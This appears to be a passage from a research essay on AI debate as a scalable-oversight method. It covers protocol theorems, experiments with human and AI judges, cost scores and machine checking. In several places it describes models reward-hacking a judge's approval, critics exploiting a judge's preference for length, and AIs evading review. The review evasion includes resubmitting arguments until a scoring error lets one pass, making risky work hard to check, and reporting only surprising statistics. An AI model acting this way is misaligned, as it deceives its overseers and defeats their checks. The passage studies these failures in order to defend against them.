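4. The protocol draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out whether the claim would then be true. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats for it. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

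Suppose Alice supports a claim with 100 subclaims that must all be true, and neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it. He then gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and the whole claim a 0% chance. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses, Bob's estimate is probably off by only one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing.

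However, a dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities when all 100 subclaims are true, and then an honest Alice gains almost nothing either. The protocol can't distinguish these cases, so an honest Alice needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument that needs all 100 subclaims has ρ = 100.

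The main theorem limits Alice's expected score over d levels of subclaims. If she is honest, has a ρ-stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, she can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1), even against a dishonest Bob. Whatever strategy she uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average score to at most

(share of questions that Alice answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

η can be arbitrarily small, but the computation Bob needs grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q)/η². With ρ = 4 and d = 2, an honest Alice earns at least 1/64, or about 0.0156, while an Alice who is right on 80% of questions earns at most 0.0125 + η. So η must be below about 0.003 to guarantee that honesty earns more. The number of subclaims, q, also has to stay low, because q × 2^(3q) is about 11 billion when q is 10.

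The limit on a dishonest Alice holds even for unstable arguments. The protocol therefore rejects some good arguments for the sake of safety, as the acceptance rule does. Both guarantees have exceptions for individual questions, and the limit applies only to Alice's average score. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and co-wrote the July 2026 revision.

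### Arguments that fail if one step is wrong

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol whose guarantee holds for every question. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob objects that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that one.

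To measure sensitivity, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. He chooses the weights with the smallest sum such that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This sum, the fractional block sensitivity, equals the stability number ρ when Alice's answers are correct. Bob then chooses a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a conclusion, and says that 66 of them do. She would have to be wrong about at least 17 of those 66 for her majority claim to be false. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the majority claim is false, checking a random paper from the 66 exposes an error at least 26% of the time, and 11 independent debates are enough for a 95% chance of catching one. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the conclusion, a single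 error would make the majority claim false, so ρ is 50 and a random check may expose an error only 2% of the time.

With d levels, Bob catches a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. He doesn't need to know which subclaim is false.

In a mathematical proof, by contrast, every step usually has to be right, so a proof with 1,000 steps has ρ = 1,000. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn what a person would judge is to ask. Under this assumption, a method that gives the right answer at least 95% of the time needs at least 900 human judgements for the 1,000-step proof. In practice, a critic can often guess where a mistake is, and a kernel can check every step without human judgements. If a library contains results that replace 900 of the steps, the minimum falls from 900 judgements to 90.

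### Tests with people and AI judges

Experiments have used simpler forms of debate. Carro and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. People's accuracy after consultancy was 48.8%, slightly lower than before. The debate group started about ten percentage points below the consultancy group and finished almost nine points above it, though the different starting points make the two changes hard to compare. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

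*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings. A single critique did about as well as a longer exchange with rebuttals.

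Debate can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while approval kept rising. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7% and kept accuracy near it for much longer. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%.

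In early runs of this experiment, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting each critique to 150 words, but the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a valid objection.

### What a cost score could add to debate

Debate protocols assume that the last subclaim is simple enough for the judge, but the theory gives no way to tell when it is. It counts the bits that the judge reads or the number of human judgements, whatever their difficulty. Deciding whether 5 + 8 + 28 equals 41 counts as one judgement, and so does deciding whether a group has property (T).

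Debaters could use a library-relative score to decide when to stop dividing a claim. They would stop once the argument for one subclaim scores below the judge's limit, given a library that neither debater can change. They could stop much sooner with some judges than with others. A specialist in group theory might settle the question about property (T) directly, while another judge would need many more levels of division or a different question.

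Stopping early can save time because each level may multiply the number of debates by ρ. Another level saves time only if it cuts the time needed to judge the final question by more than a factor of ρ. If ρ is 4, catching one wrong answer with three levels may take about 64 debates on average, or 192 hours at three hours per judgement. A fourth level might reduce each judgement to one hour, but it raises the number of debates to 256 and the total to 256 hours.

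A limit on the score could also replace the word limit on critics, so that even a short objection could exceed it by relying on ideas the judge doesn't know. No one seems to have tried this, and critics would probably learn to exploit mistakes in the score as they exploited the judge's preference for length.

### Sorting, acceptance and training

Errors in the score do more damage the more strongly the AI's work is selected for low scores. This selection is weakest when people use the score only to sort work for review. A team with 10 hours and five arguments that take 1, 2, 3, 8 and 20 hours to check could check the first three and have 4 hours left. If a score is wrong, the team wastes some time but still checks each argument before accepting it.

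Sorting is less safe if people also use work that nobody has reviewed. An AI could then avoid scrutiny by making its riskiest work hard to check. The team could prevent this by holding back everything it hasn't reviewed, or by reviewing a random sample, regardless of how hard the work is to check.

A threshold for acceptance puts more pressure on the measure because the AI can keep resubmitting an argument until a scoring error lets it pass. Suppose an argument takes 40 hours to check, the limit is 30 hours, and the score has random errors with a standard deviation of 5 hours. A single version has about a 2% chance of passing, but if the AI writes 100 versions with independent errors, there is about a 90% chance that at least one passes.

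Using the score as a training reward adds even more pressure, because the model can learn to cause errors in the score. Wang's experiment shows this with a judge's approval as the reward. Before this training, the smallest model was right about 33% of the time, and a judge three times its size approved 68% of its answers. After 150 training steps, the judge approved all of them, but only 9% were right. With a stronger judge, approval rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%.

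Neither this experiment nor the one by Kenton and colleagues used a library-relative score as the reward. A score with full charging may be harder to exploit than an AI judge's opinion, but it measures only cost. Training would still need a separate reward for correctness, and people would need to check some outputs with a method not used in training.

### Concepts that people learn from AI

People can learn new concepts from AI systems, as the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves seem to have done. Someone has to decide when to add such a concept to the library.

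Reviewers are poorly placed to make this decision alone. Every addition lowers the measured cost of their future work and lets more arguments through, so they have a reason to approve it, as does the AI that proposed the concept. It would be better for a separate group of maintainers to look for cases where the concept is misleading and test whether reviewers can use it, without the AI's help, to tell correct arguments from faulty ones.

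Maintainers could also require a minimum level of scrutiny. Kallel and El Louadi propose four levels for formal results:

1. A kernel has checked the proof.
2. The authors have also separated the statement so that others can examine it.
3. A named expert has examined the statement.
4. Someone has also published an argument that it matches the informal question.

They place OpenAI's ten results from August 2026 at the second level. A library that people rely on should probably require at least the third.

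New concepts can introduce errors. In formal mathematics, the kernel rejects false theorems but not misleading definitions. Other fields may have no such check. Suppose an AI teaches security reviewers the concept of a "contained" change, meaning a change to one program that can't affect any other, and a quick way to recognise one. If the method overlooks files that several programs share, reviewers will wrongly accept some later arguments that call a change contained. Practice would make them faster and more confident, but no more accurate.

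Small error rates add up when arguments rely on many entries. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and an argument uses 50 of them, there is only about a 61% chance that all of them are correct. Maintainers should therefore record which accepted arguments rely on each entry. If an entry turns out to be wrong, people can then find and recheck everything that depends on it.

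### The case for relying on machine checking

If a machine can check an argument, it may seem unnecessary for people to understand it. The best case for this view comes from mathematics. Kallel and El Louadi emphasise the limits of machine checking, but they still call a kernel's guarantee the strongest in mathematics. They praise OpenAI's August release because its proofs have no missing steps, use only three standard axioms and work with a second, independent kernel. People make more mistakes than kernels, and engineers already use many theorems whose proofs they have never read.

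On this view, a cost limit should apply only to the theorem's statement and definitions. This seems right for mathematics when truth is all that matters, but people still have to examine the statement and definitions. Kallel and El Louadi report that OpenAI's model cost less than $2,000 per problem to run in the August release. At that price, $200,000 would pay for at least 100 results. If a specialist needs three days to examine a statement, and the field's specialists can spare 60 days a year between them, they can examine only 20 statements a year. Kallel and El Louadi expect the number of qualified readers to stay roughly fixed for some years, though they acknowledge that more mathematicians are learning formal languages.

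Machine checking has clearer limits outside mathematics. A kernel can confirm that a program meets its specification, but the program may still be insecure if the specification leaves out a kind of attack. Rules for finance or legal compliance are often only partly formal, so a program can check only part of what people want.

Li and colleagues describe an AI agent that carries out a social science project. The agent could calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups of people, then report only the most surprising one. Every calculation might be correct, so a program that reran them would find no mistake. But with hundreds of statistics, at least one is likely to look surprising by chance. The researchers may not have written a rule against this for a checker to apply. A reviewer who understands the method would know to ask how many statistics the agent calculated.

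Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest using Lean proofs for the mathematical subclaims in such work and debate for those that rest on uncertain evidence. In the social science project, a kernel could check the statistical theorems and a program could repeat the calculations. Debaters would argue about whether the agent chose its analysis before or after seeing the results.
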